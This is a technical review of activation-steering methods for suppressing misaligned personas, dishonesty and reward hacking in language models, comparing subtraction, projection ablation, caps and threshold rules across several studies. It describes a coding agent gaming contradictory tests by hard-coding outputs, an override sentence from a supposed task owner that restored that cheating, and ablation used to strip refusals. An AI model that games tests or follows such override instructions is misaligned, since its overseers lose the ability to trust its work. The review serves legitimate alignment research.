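A direct test would compare applying the same subtraction at every token with applying it only where the feature is active. If restricting it to active tokens removed most of the damage, the benefit would come from choosing when to intervene. Capping an ordinary persona direction at a suitable threshold could then give the same benefit without an autoencoder.

Because the clamp depends entirely on the encoder to detect the persona, it can also fail to act when it should. Templeton and colleagues found that strong feature activations were reliably about the expected subject, but they had more difficulty measuring how often a feature stays inactive when its subject is present. A clamp at zero makes no correction in those cases. The toxic persona feature may be prone to this problem, since its highest activations often fall on words other than the ones that reveal the bad character.

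## Which operation suppresses most for the least damage in direct comparisons?

No published study appears to have tested subtraction, projection ablation and clamping on the same misaligned persona. Emergent misalignment researchers tend to test one operation at a time. Drake and Eberstadt halved misalignment with ablation and compared this with a random ablation, which left the rate near 22%, but not with subtraction or clamping. Nadaf also used only ablation to suppress misalignment at generation time.

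Two studies from 2026 come closest to comparing the three operations directly, but neither includes projection ablation. Herbster and colleagues compare a fixed push with two rules that act only past a threshold, in models given a system prompt to behave badly. Meek and colleagues compare a fixed push with caps and floors, but they target reward hacking, a behaviour rather than a persona.

### Fixed addition against two threshold rules

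Herbster and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B under the dishonesty prompts described earlier and under prompts that tell the model to be cold towards a user in emotional distress. They used 112 test scenarios for honesty and 40 test prompts for compassion. To find each direction, they trained a linear classifier to tell good answers from bad ones by their average activations. Each direction was almost the same as the difference between the mean activations of good and bad answers, except for honesty in Qwen, where the cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.80.

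Their directions point towards the good trait, so all three methods add them. One method is fixed addition. The other two, the target rule and the mirror rule described earlier, change only tokens on the bad side of the classifier's boundary.

For each method, the researchers picked the setting with the highest trait score that stayed within their coherence limit. The edits covered the prompt and the response; restricting them to the response weakened all three methods. Each cell gives the trait score and then coherence, both out of 100:

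| | Llama, honesty | Llama, compassion | Qwen, honesty | Qwen, compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 / 95 | 81 / 94 | 94 / 95 | 83 / 95 |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 / 94 | 25 / 88 | 31 / 94 | 20 / 91 |
| Fixed addition | 75 / 89 | 78 / 87 | 80 / 93 | 71 / 95 |
| Target rule | 77 / 87 | 75 / 91 | 66 / 92 | 77 / 95 |
| Mirror rule | 62 / 89 | 71 / 95 | 54 / 93 | 78 / 95 |

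No method is best at restoring good behaviour in every case. In Llama, fixed addition and the target rule restore honesty about equally well, given error margins of roughly 3 points, and the mirror rule restores it less. In Qwen, fixed addition restores honesty much better than either threshold rule but restores compassion the least.

Some of these differences may only reflect the range of strengths that the researchers tested. For honesty, the chosen settings of the target and mirror rules were the strongest tested in both models, and coherence was still above the limit, so stronger settings might have matched fixed addition. However, the chosen setting of fixed addition for honesty in Qwen was also the strongest tested.

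On MASK, a separate benchmark that tests whether models contradict their stated beliefs under pressure, the three methods' results were closer together. Llama's honesty rate rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target rule, 77.1% with fixed addition and 75.5% with the mirror rule. Qwen's rose from 63.2% to between 76% and 79% with all three.

### The cost to general ability

The methods differ more on ordinary tasks. These are Llama's MMLU scores at the settings above:

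| | Honesty direction | Compassion direction |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Fixed addition | about 69 | about 75 |
| Target rule | 65.8 | 78.3 |
| Mirror rule | 78.9 | 82.1 |

The mirror rule did the least damage in both columns. For honesty it also restored the least, so it may have done less damage partly because it steered more weakly. That explanation is less convincing for compassion, where the mirror rule restored 46 of the 56 points lost to the malicious prompt and lowered MMLU by 0.1 points. Fixed addition restored 53 points and lowered MMLU by about 7.

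Fixed addition is also easy to overdo. With the compassion direction at higher coefficients, Llama's MMLU accuracy fell below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, and answers grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. Coherence also dropped severely at high coefficients for edits past layer 30, although the best layer was 29. The threshold rules worked over a wider range of layers and coefficients, which makes them easier to set up on a new model. They add no noticeable time, since every method ran at about 61 milliseconds per token, the same as the unsteered model.

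The largest difference between the methods appeared with a third trait, which Herbster and colleagues added because they had developed the threshold rules on the other two. The malicious prompt told the model to insult people. In Llama, all three methods raised the non-toxicity score from 19.6 to between 79 and 85, compared with 89.2 for a good prompt. The researchers then ran AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares steered and unsteered answers to ordinary requests, so a 50% win rate means no loss. Fixed addition won 37% of comparisons at a coefficient of 1 and 6% at 3, the coefficient that had restored the trait. The target rule stayed between 44% and 51% at every setting, and the mirror rule between 49% and 53%. The trait scores come from layer 26 and the AlpacaEval results from layer 29, so the comparison isn't exact, but a gap of three layers is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

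AlpacaEval and MMLU contain ordinary requests, so these figures measure the damage from leaving the steering on all the time. An operator who could detect the bad persona and apply a fixed push only when it appeared would avoid much of that damage.

Fixed addition did better in Qwen. The threshold rules kept MMLU within about 2.5 points of the unsteered score. Fixed addition lowered the score with the compassion direction, but the researchers mention no such loss with the honesty direction at the chosen setting. Fixed addition, the simplest method, also restored honesty the most, apparently with little damage.

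### Why the target rule damaged ordinary answers

With the honesty direction, the target rule lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, more than fixed addition did, although it should have done less damage because it leaves good tokens alone. This happened because Llama's activations on neutral text, such as exam questions, lay around or below the honesty boundary. The classifier that set the boundary was trained on honest and dishonest answers about workplace mistakes, with no neutral examples.

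The target rule then moved those tokens a long way. Herbster and colleagues set the target at the average projection of honest answers plus a chosen number of standard deviations, here 36. The standard deviation is small because they computed it from averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens do, but the target is still far outside the range of those averages.

The mirror rule handles the same misplaced boundary much better. At its chosen strength of 4, it moves a token by eight times its distance from the boundary. Suppose the boundary is at 0 and the target is at 10:

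| Token's projection | Push under the target rule | Push under the mirror rule |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (clearly dishonest) | 11.5 | 12 |
| −0.2 (neutral) | 10.2 | 1.6 |

Both rules push the dishonest token about equally hard, but the target rule pushes the neutral token almost as far as the dishonest one, while the mirror rule hardly moves it. In Qwen, the target rule lowered MMLU by at most about 0.6 points with the honesty direction. The researchers conclude that the target rule's failure comes from where the boundary fell in Llama, not from the rule itself.

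Anyone choosing a threshold should therefore first measure neutral text as well as good and bad answers. The neutral text also has to resemble what users will send. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) measured where different languages lie on the Assistant Axis in Qwen3-32B and found that floors calibrated in English did not transfer to other languages.

The drop in MMLU also makes one of the study's most striking results harder to interpret. In a version of the game Among Us, two impostors lie to the rest of the crew. Steering Llama's impostors towards honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with the mirror rule. The researchers left out fixed addition because less capable impostors might lose for that reason alone. But the target rule lowered Llama's MMLU score more than fixed addition did, so the 95% win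 rate might also reflect less capable impostors.

### Long conversations and a fine-tuned model

Damage that builds up over a conversation may not show in single answers. Herbster and colleagues had one copy of the model play the user and another play the steered assistant, for 5 turns in 20 honesty scenarios and for 10 turns in 40 conversations about emotional distress. They measured repetition by the share of sentences close in meaning to one from an earlier turn and by how many four-word sequences recurred. Both measures rise in any long conversation, so they compared the steered models with unsteered ones.

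All three methods maintained the good trait throughout. Llama repeated itself most under fixed addition, less under the target rule and least under the mirror rule. In the honesty scenarios, the mirror rule produced no more repetition than the honest unsteered model did. In the conversations about distress, coherence declined under fixed addition and the share of four-word sequences repeated within a single answer rose from about 4% to 18%, changes that a test of single answers would have missed.

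The threshold rules also partly repaired the Llama model fine-tuned on risky financial data, mentioned earlier:

| | Misaligned answers | Average alignment | Honesty on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| Fine-tuned model | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| With the target rule | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| With the mirror rule | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

Honesty rose well above its original level, but about half of the misaligned answers remained. A model can give reckless advice without being dishonest, so a direction for honesty probably covers only part of what fine-tuning changed. The test included neither fixed addition nor a random direction, so it doesn't show whether the threshold rules did better than a simpler intervention would have.

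### Addition against caps in a coding agent

Meek and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with contradictory tests, so the model could either submit an honest solution that would fail or cheat, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. They used the unaltered versions of the tasks to check whether steering harmed its ability to program. Each run allowed up to 120 turns. They steered at layer 35, on the reasoning tokens the model generated.

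They applied the cap and the subtraction along the same difference-of-averages direction, so only the operation differs. The brackets give 90% intervals:

| Setting | Runs with cheating | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27% (18–37) | 75% (65–83) |
| Cap at 0 | 10% (5–18) | 75% (65–83) |
| Cap at −8 | 3% (1–10) | 77% (67–84) |
| Cap at −16 | 0% (0–4) | 73% (63–82) |
| Adding −2 | 3% (1–10) | 72% (61–80) |
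| Adding −6 | 0% (0–4) | 77% (67–84) |
| Adding −8 | 0% (0–4) | 70% (60–79) |

Both operations nearly ended the cheating, and neither clearly reduced the number of tasks solved. The intervals are wide because each figure comes from only 60 runs. At a solve rate of about 75%, two settings would have to differ by about 13 percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. The 60 runs are 30 tasks attempted twice, so if both attempts at a task tend to have the same result, the intervals should be even wider.

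Clipping short spikes along the direction may not be necessary to reduce cheating. Adding −2 lowers a spike by only 2 and leaves its shape unchanged, yet it worked about as well as the cap at −8. One argument for the cap was that cheating tends to follow these spikes, since the highest projection in a stretch of reasoning predicted a cheating edit better than the average did. With both operations, some of the drop in cheating may come from the model submitting sooner, because moving away from cheating along this direction also partly moves the model towards finishing the task.

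Adding a written specification of honest conduct to the system prompt did as well as steering, with 2% cheating and 77% of ordinary tasks solved. But it was easier to undo. One sentence from a supposed task owner, telling the model to ignore any rule that stopped the tests from passing, brought back most of the cheating.

Outside coding, addition suppressed more than capping. Meek and colleagues used 309 natural-language prompts that invite a model to game its instructions. They also used two other kinds of vector. They optimised one kind directly, training it to make honest statements more likely and cheating statements less likely. The other is the average activation on sentences where the model cites the written specification, minus the average on the rest of its reasoning:

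| Vector and setting | Cheating | Degenerate answers |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 42% | 4% |
| Optimised, cap at −15 | 23% | 3% |
| Optimised, cap at −25 | 18% | 8% |
| Optimised, adding 24 | 12% | 6% |
| Optimised, adding 28 | 6% | 11% |
| Specification, floor at 40 | 30% | 7% |
| Specification, adding 24 | 27% | 3% |

Adding the optimised vector at 24 gave less cheating and slightly fewer degenerate answers than capping at −25. But the researchers trained separate optimised vectors for capping and addition, so addition may have done better because its training found a better direction. The specification rows use the same vector for both operations, and addition did slightly better there too. That lead was larger on the coding tasks, where adding 8 left 3% cheating and the strictest floor left 10%.

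### Measuring how far a push goes

A cap that suppresses about as much as addition could still be preferable if it disturbs the model less. To compare the two, Meek and colleagues used the average push per token described earlier, scaled by how much activations normally vary. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of ordinary activations at the edited layer, which records how much they vary in each direction and which directions vary together. For an edit that moves an activation a distance c along v, the size of the push is

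|c| × √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

This is the Mahalanobis length of the edit. It measures the push in standard deviations of the activation's component along v, given the rest of the activation. Suppose that component has a standard deviation of 4 across all tokens, but only 1 once the rest of the activation is known. A push of 4 then counts as 4 standard deviations rather than one, because it produces a combination that the model almost never generates by itself.

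The researchers report that capping perturbs the model less on average than uniform addition does, but they measured this on only five runs per setting, compared with 60 for the cheating and solve rates. The average could also be smaller despite large perturbations on a few tokens. More importantly, the smaller perturbation did not measurably increase the number of tasks solved in this experiment.

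### Why a threshold protected one model and not the other

Thresholds preserved general ability in most of the experiments by Herbster and colleagues, but showed no clear benefit for the coding agent. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

The size of the push most likely explains why the results differ, because a threshold can only prevent damage that a fixed push would cause. The weakest addition that Meek and colleagues tried cut cheating to 3%, so they never needed a damaging coefficient along that direction. Herbster and colleagues needed a push two to five times the whole gap between good and bad answers to overcome an explicit malicious instruction.

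The precision of the tests matters nearly as much. Fixed addition with the compassion direction lowered Llama's MMLU score by about 7 points, and the coding study's intervals were too wide to detect a loss of that size. A coding agent can also read a failed test and try again over dozens of turns, while MMLU gives no chance to correct a wrong answer.

The choice of threshold may also have mattered. A cap at 0 left cheating at 10%, and the caps that worked better were much stricter. The stricter caps probably changed a lot of harmless reasoning, and the more tokens a cap changes, the more it resembles a subtraction.

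The effect of the layer is harder to judge. Llama, which lost the most ability, was edited about a third of the way up the network, at layers 26 and 29 of 80, while the two Qwen models were edited about halfway up. An earlier edit leaves more layers to amplify a disturbance, which could explain Llama's larger loss, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute the loss to the layer.

Small differences in lost ability are unreliable. *How Far Can You Steer?* chose additive steering settings that kept the estimated loss on three benchmarks within a limit, then tested them on fresh questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. That share was 72.7% with a limit of 3 points and 76.8% with 5 points. The changes in behaviour carried over to the fresh questions much more reliably than the limits on damage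 did.

The direction may also matter more than the operation. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, Herbster's team's summary of its own work, attributes the method's success mainly to careful contrasting examples. Lu and colleagues tried their floor along the direction in which characters differ most, which is close but not identical to the Assistant Axis. There, the floor reduced both models' abilities more and prevented fewer harmful answers than the same floor along the Assistant Axis.

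### Removing a direction against adding one

*SteeringSafety* is the nearest comparison for projection ablation. It measures how steering one behaviour disturbs others, using 17 datasets and three small models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B). Two of its five methods are ablations. One projects the direction out at every layer, and the other replaces each token's component along the direction with an average at a single layer. The other three methods add a vector. None of the five is a cap or floor, and none of the models has a misaligned persona.

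The benchmark calls the side effects "entanglement". For every dataset outside the steered behaviour, it takes the change in score, squares it, averages the squares and takes the root. Dividing the improvement in the steered behaviour by this number gives the benefit per unit of side effect. The ranges below run across the three models, except that the harmfulness range for ablation at every layer covers only Llama and Qwen:

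| Method | Harmfulness | Hallucination | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation at every layer | 4.48 to 6.50 | −0.66 to 0.49 | 5.22 to 6.76 |
| Ablation with the average restored | 5.96 to 9.40 | −0.96 to 1.16 | 2.00 to 4.08 |
| Addition, difference of averages | 0.00 to 0.87 | 0.04 to 0.77 | −0.41 to 4.14 |
| Addition, main axis of variation | −0.25 to 0.53 | −0.79 to 1.71 | 1.77 to 5.18 |
| Addition at several layers | −0.73 to 0.30 | −0.31 to 0.89 | 1.40 to 8.70 |

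The measure of side effects can't be negative, so a negative ratio means that steering moved the behaviour the wrong way. Ablation scores far better in the harmfulness column, where the aim was to make models comply with harmful requests. That amounts to removing refusal, the task for which this form of ablation became popular. Ablation was not consistently the best method on hallucination or bias, where the aim, as with a bad persona, is to suppress something unwanted. The methods also differ in their layers, tokens and ways of finding the direction, so even the harmfulness column isn't a clean test of ablation against addition.

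The pattern of side effects is more useful for judging the other studies. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% in all cases. The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging the conversation, and in moral and political judgements. Tests like MMLU and programming tasks therefore cover the abilities that steering disturbs least, and a steered model could pass them despite having become more sycophantic.

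*SteeringSafety* also tried steering only on prompts that resembled the target. For harmfulness, this kept the full effect and reduced side effects to nearly the level of a more cautious setting. It did poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold, so the steering came on too often. Llama's honesty boundary had a similar fault, since its threshold also could not separate text that needed steering from ordinary text.

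### Does it help to keep an activation's length?

Subtraction and ablation both change an activation's length, and some researchers suspect that this causes the damage. They instead rotate the activation towards the wanted direction, leaving its length unchanged. *Spherical Steering* reports that this kind of rotation beat additive methods by about 10% on three multiple-choice benchmarks while maintaining the quality of open-ended text.

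*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* tests the reasoning behind this. A token's projection is the product of two things:

p = ‖h‖ cos θ

Here ‖h‖ is the activation's length and θ is its angle to the direction. The study covers three traits (truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity) in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Classifiers given only the angles recognised the traits almost as well as classifiers given the full activations, while classifiers given only the length did little better than guessing. So the traits are encoded in the angle, as supporters of rotation assume.

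Keeping the activation's length fixed made strong edits more damaging. The study compared two methods that turn each token's activation to the same angle. One rotates the activation without changing its length, and the other adds as much of the vector as that token needs and lets the length grow. At the strongest setting, where the cosine is 0.7, the rotation raised perplexity far more and lost more accuracy on MMLU. Making the rotated activations 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the trait scores by at most about 2.5 points.

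Geometry may explain the difference. Take an activation that starts at right angles to the direction. Rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 shrinks the part that carries everything else to 71% of its former length, since √(1 − 0.7²) is about 0.71. Adding enough of the direction to reach the same cosine leaves that part unchanged and makes the whole activation about 1.4 times as long. The study's explanation is that a fixed length leaves too little room for other information. That explanation is incomplete, because layers normalise their inputs, and the next layer would receive nearly the same input after either operation. The extra length may instead matter later, by changing how much weight the outputs of later layers have in the running total.

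Rescaling activations to their original length after fixed addition made little difference to the results, so there is no clear reason to restore the length when subtracting a persona direction. How the push varies between tokens seems to matter more. The method that gave each token its own coefficient, which is close to a two-sided clamp on the angle, combined strong control with low perplexity on all four datasets. However, all of these edits push towards a trait, and none of the experiments removes a direction or steers a misaligned persona.

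## Should the intervention cover the prompt or only the response?

Herbster and colleagues tested each of their three methods twice, once on every token and once on only the tokens the model generated. Steering the prompt as well restored much more good behaviour, probably because of how a transformer stores its prompt.

### What the model stores

Before it writes anything, a model processes the whole prompt, computing a key vector and a value vector for every token at each layer. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) explain in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* that the model saves these in a cache so it doesn't have to process the prompt again for each new token. When the model processes a new token, each attention head compares that token's query vector with all the stored keys, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the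 stored values.

Suppose an experimenter subtracts αv after layer 26 of an 80-layer model. All-token steering changes the keys and values that the model stores for the prompt from layer 27 upwards. Response-only steering leaves them unchanged, so a malicious instruction in the prompt keeps influencing every new token. Neither kind of steering changes the prompt's keys and values at layers 1 to 26, so all-token steering weakens the instruction but doesn't delete it.

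The size of the difference depends on where the attention goes. If w₁, w₂ and so on are a head's weights and W is the matrix that turns activations into values, the head's output is

w₁Wh₁ + w₂Wh₂ + …

Subtracting αv from some of the tokens changes the head's output by −αsWv, where s is those tokens' share of the head's total attention weight. Under all-token steering, s is 1. Early in an answer, a head might put 90% of its attention weight on the prompt, so response-only steering would change its output by only a tenth as much. This calculation ignores normalisation and the edit's effect on the attention weights. Response-only steering isn't ten times weaker overall, because both kinds of steering also edit the new token's own activation directly.

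Response-only steering also can't affect the first word of the answer, because the model computes that word from the activation of the last prompt token. This matters because an opening "No" or "Sure" can determine much of what follows.

In a conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the next prompt. If the software keeps the cache, the keys and values stored for those answers still reflect the steering. If it reprocesses the whole transcript as prompt, response-only steering leaves the recomputed keys and values unsteered, so the earlier steering carries over only through the text of the answers.

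### The same methods with and without the prompt

The table shows results under the malicious system prompts, with the all-token figure first and the response-only figure second. "Gap recovered" is the share of the gap between the malicious-prompt and good-prompt results that steering closed. For honesty, the malicious and good prompts give 24 and 93 in Llama, and 31 and 94 in Qwen. For compassion, they give 25 and 81 in Llama, and 20 and 83 in Qwen.

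| Model and trait | Method | Trait score | Gap recovered | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | Fixed addition | 75 / 38 | 74% / 20% | 89 / 91 |
| | Target rule | 77 / 42 | 77% / 26% | 87 / 89 |
| | Mirror rule | 62 / 42 | 55% / 26% | 89 / 91 |
| Llama, compassion | Fixed addition | 78 / 62 | 95% / 66% | 87 / 93 |
| | Target rule | 75 / 62 | 89% / 66% | 91 / 94 |
| | Mirror rule | 71 / 62 | 82% / 66% | 95 / 94 |
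| Qwen, honesty | Fixed addition | 80 / 45 | 78% / 22% | 93 / 91 |
| | Target rule | 66 / 47 | 56% / 25% | 92 / 92 |
| | Mirror rule | 54 / 39 | 37% / 13% | 93 / 93 |
| Qwen, compassion | Fixed addition | 71 / 60 | 81% / 63% | 95 / 93 |
| | Target rule | 77 / 58 | 90% / 60% | 95 / 94 |
| | Mirror rule | 78 / 58 | 92% / 60% | 95 / 95 |

All-token steering recovered more in all twelve comparisons, though three of them also differed in layer or coefficient. For compassion in Llama, the target and mirror rules acted at layer 29 with all tokens and at layer 32 with response tokens only. For compassion in Qwen, the target rule had a coefficient of 24 with all tokens and 36 with response tokens only. These differences are unlikely to matter much, since all-token steering also recovered more in the other nine comparisons.

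In Llama, response-only steering was more coherent in five of the six comparisons, by 2 to 6 points. The largest gain was for compassion with fixed addition. The exception was compassion with the mirror rule, where coherence was 1 point lower. In Qwen, response-only steering was never more coherent and was sometimes less coherent, by up to 2 points.

Steering only the response, rather than all tokens, lowered the honesty score much more than the compassion score. Compassion is largely a matter of tone, which steering can shift word by word. The honesty test measures whether the model will admit a particular mistake that the system prompt tells it to hide, which probably depends more on that instruction. The model also has to get the details of the mistake from the system prompt, so all-token steering's honesty score of 75 or more suggests that it weakened the instruction to hide the mistake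 but left most of the prompt's information usable.

Herbster and colleagues also attribute the advantage to weakening the malicious prompt before generation begins. They didn't isolate this effect, which would require a run that steers only the prompt or only the instruction to deflect.

### Can a stronger push make up for fewer tokens?

Comparing at equal coefficients may understate how well response-only steering works, because editing fewer tokens disturbs the model less. In seven of the twelve response-only runs, the chosen strength was the highest tested and coherence was still above the minimum, so stronger steering might have done better.

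Weak steering can't easily explain the largest gap in Llama, though. For honesty with fixed addition, the researchers tried coefficients up to 5 and chose 4 for both response-only and all-token steering. In Qwen, the highest honesty score at any layer or strength was about 50 with response-only steering and about 80 with all-token steering.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much steering a model tolerates in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. They added vectors for 100 concepts to two small models and raised the coefficient until most answers began to break down:

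| Tokens edited | Gemma-2B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |

Response-only steering could use a coefficient 17 to 27 times as large as all-token steering could before the text broke. Most of the damage under all-token steering seems to come from editing the prompt, since editing the prompt alone broke the text at nearly the same coefficient. However, the answers were at most 32 tokens long, so the effects of response-only edits had little text over which to build up. Herbster and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens, and the largest usable coefficient for response-only steering is probably lower at that length.

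Zhu and Zhu (2026) work out the exchange rate between strength and number of tokens in *One Token Can Be Enough*. To have the same effect on an attention head's output by editing one token instead of many, multiply the coefficient by

(total attention weight on the many) / (attention weight on the one)

If the prompt receives 90% of the attention and its last token receives 9%, the push on that token alone must be ten times as large to match steering the whole prompt. This ratio is exact for the attention values if the attention weights don't change. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the predicted strength matched full steering more closely than the other strengths the researchers tried. They warn that it may not be the best strength for behaviour, because a close match to full steering may also reproduce its damage.

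Response-only steering can overcome a malicious prompt for some traits. Izawa and colleagues almost completely suppressed the evil persona in Qwen2.5-7B by steering only generated tokens, though the same approach did poorly against hallucination. Response-only steering may have worked so much better against their evil prompt than in the honesty test because the evil prompt called for a general attitude, while the honesty prompt told the model to conceal a particular fact. The models and scoring also differ between the two tests.

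### What happens to the user's question

All-token steering changes how the model represents the user's question along with the malicious instruction. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* gives the best evidence that this has a cost. Its vectors make a model mention a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and the researchers trained them to work at particular token positions. They scored answers from 0 to 2 for how well they included the concept, and gave a separate overall score that also reflects fluency and relevance to the request. These are the best scores in Qwen2.5-32B:

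| Tokens edited | Concept | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Whole prompt | 1.58 | 0.88 |
| First two and last two prompt tokens | 1.33 | 1.16 |

Editing the whole prompt made the concept appear most strongly but gave the worst answers overall. Editing just four prompt tokens gave the best balance between concept strength and answer quality.

Steering did much more damage on school mathematics problems. The same model solved 97% of them without steering, 78.2% with four prompt tokens steered, and 6.6% with both the prompt and the response steered. The experiment had no response-only version, so it can't show how much of the damage came from editing the prompt and how much from editing the response. Adding an irrelevant concept is also a harsher test than removing a persona, since even a written instruction to mention the concept lowered the score to 93.4%.

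The researchers also tested prompts that told the model to avoid the concept, which conflict with steering much as a malicious system prompt does. Vectors applied to the whole sequence at full strength held up best against these prompts. That fits the results for honesty and compassion, where steering more tokens also made it easier to override an instruction.

Herbster and colleagues ran their capability benchmarks only with all-token steering, so we don't know whether response-only steering would have avoided the losses that fixed addition caused in Llama.

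### What other researchers chose

Gao and colleagues name earlier work for each convention they test. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) add their vectors to all prompt tokens, and Rimsky and colleagues (2024), who introduced contrastive activation addition, add theirs to every token generated after the prompt. The work on personas and misbehaviour is just as varied:

| Study | Behaviour | Tokens edited |
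|---|---|---|
| Izawa and colleagues | Persona traits | Generated tokens |
| Meek and colleagues | Reward hacking | Generated reasoning tokens |
| Cao and colleagues | Misalignment, which they induced | Whole prompt and the first few generated tokens |
| Lu and colleagues | Drift from the assistant character | Every token |
| OpenAI | Emergent misalignment | Every token |

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which uses role vectors against sycophancy, also edits all positions.

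The paired runs by Herbster and colleagues seem to be the only direct test of how bad behaviour changes with which tokens the intervention covers. The other results show that a particular choice of tokens can work, but not that it works better than another.

Meek and colleagues steered only the model's reasoning, which suits their setting. Their directions come from sentences in that reasoning, and much of their coding agent's context is code and tool output that has no persona to correct. At the strongest settings, this steering was enough to end the cheating. The model cheats when it calls a tool to write code, and those tokens aren't part of the reasoning, so steering must have influenced them indirectly, through the reasoning that came before. However, the system prompt didn't tell the model to cheat, so response-only steering had no explicit instruction to overcome.

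### When the misalignment is in the weights

When a fine-tuned model gives a misaligned answer to a harmless question, the prompt contains no malicious instruction to weaken, so the main reason for steering the prompt doesn't apply. But fine-tuning also changes how the model represents ordinary prompts, so the persona may already be present before the answer begins.

Cao and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They ran 6,000 coding requests, without answers, through an ordinary model and a version fine-tuned on insecure code, then averaged the difference in activations over the prompt tokens. Adding this difference to the ordinary model's activations made it give harmful answers in unrelated areas, so fine-tuning had shifted the prompt activations in a way that can cause broad misalignment. The experiment doesn't show whether the shift acts mainly through the prompt, because they also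 added it to the first few generated tokens.

OpenAI's work on assistant features supports the same conclusion. The most weakened feature is normally strongest at a marker at the end of the prompt, so steering only the response would miss that marker.

However, fine-tuned weights affect every generated token, whatever the stored prompt contains. Steering the response should therefore matter more against fine-tuning than against a malicious prompt. Steering all tokens may still work better than steering only the response in a fine-tuned model, but the advantage is probably smaller than with a malicious prompt.

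No one seems to have published a direct test. Herbster and colleagues steered their financially misaligned Llama but did not include a response-only version. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) fine-tunes models on trait data, but it uses only the original model when subtracting persona vectors at generation time, to separate the effects of steering from those of fine-tuning. A fair test would use one direction on one misaligned fine-tune, search for the best coefficient separately for each set of steered tokens, and compare the results at equal coherence. It could also include a version that steers the response and the marker just before it, but not the user's question.

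### Steering only the start of the answer

Zhu and Zhu tested whether steering can stop after a few tokens. They steered for either one or five tokens, starting at the last prompt token, and compared this with steering throughout the answer. They used four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five tasks: refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness and two rules for formatting the answer to a math problem.

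Steering only one or a few tokens often kept much of the effect and reduced general ability less than steering throughout the response. In one example, steering only the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry" and refuse a request for drug synthesis steps. Steering five tokens generally gave more control than steering one but reduced ability somewhat, and steering throughout was sometimes stronger than either. The effect didn't depend only on the opening words, because brief steering also changed how the model formatted its final answer after reasoning. It's unclear from these experiments whether a lasting internal state carries the effect forward or the model continues in line with what it has already written.

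Steering only at the start hasn't been tried against a misaligned persona, and its effect may not last. Herbster and colleagues argue for steering throughout the answer because ordinary safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens and is easy to get around. A fine-tuned model could begin politely and return to the misaligned persona a paragraph later.

Another approach is to decide at each token whether to steer, as a cap already does. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) tried a similar check while models wrote summaries, skipping the edit whenever the activation was already far enough in the desired direction. This reduced the damage to the text but also weakened control. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) instead steers a random share of the tokens, without having to determine which ones matter.

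Belitsky and colleagues avoid repeated edits by changing the cache once, after the model has processed the prompt. They add vectors to one token's stored keys and values at every layer. Because the model never recomputes these entries, the edits can't compound from one layer to the next. The researchers designed the method to make small models reason step by step. It raised Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge from 74.3% to 79.3%, while ordinary activation steering scored 74.2%. A version that subtracts a persona direction could also edit the lower layers, where the malicious instruction remains intact after an edit at layer 26.

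## Do subtraction and projection still differ when applied during fine-tuning?

During fine-tuning, the optimiser adjusts the edited model's weights to reduce the training loss, and these adjustments can offset the edit. This can't happen when the model is only generating text, because its weights are fixed. A subtraction is much easier to offset than a projection, so the choice between them may determine whether misalignment rises or falls.

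Suppose an experimenter edits one layer during training and switches the edit off before testing. Under subtraction, any change that earlier layers make along v still reaches the later layers. If a larger component along v lowers the training loss, the earlier layers can learn to raise it by α, which cancels the edit. Under projection, the later layers receive zero along v regardless of what the earlier layers produce. The loss then doesn't depend on that component, so its gradient along v is zero and gives the optimiser no signal to change it.

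A toy case shows how far apart the results can be. Let the model start with a projection of 1, and let the training data be easiest to fit when later layers receive a projection of 3. If only the earlier layers can change, training ends as follows:

| Edit during training | Projection that later layers receive | Model's own projection, edit off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Subtract 4 | 3 | 7 |
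| Add 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Project out | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting the persona direction v during fine-tuning leaves a model further along v than ordinary fine-tuning would. In a real fine-tune, the later layers also change and may become more or less sensitive to v, so the model may not compensate for the subtraction exactly.

### A subtraction that doubled misalignment

Drake and Eberstadt found such a reversal when they fine-tuned all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the persona direction. Averaged across three training runs, the share of misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, with an increase of 23 to 27 percentage points in each run.

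They think that taking the persona away increases the pressure to learn it, and that training then overshoots. Nadaf stresses that subtraction drives the projection negative, while projecting the direction out only brings it to zero. In the toy case, though, what matters is that the optimiser can respond to the subtraction, whatever the sign of the projection. Subtracting 1 would bring the starting projection to exactly zero, as projecting out would, and training would still raise the model's own projection to 4.

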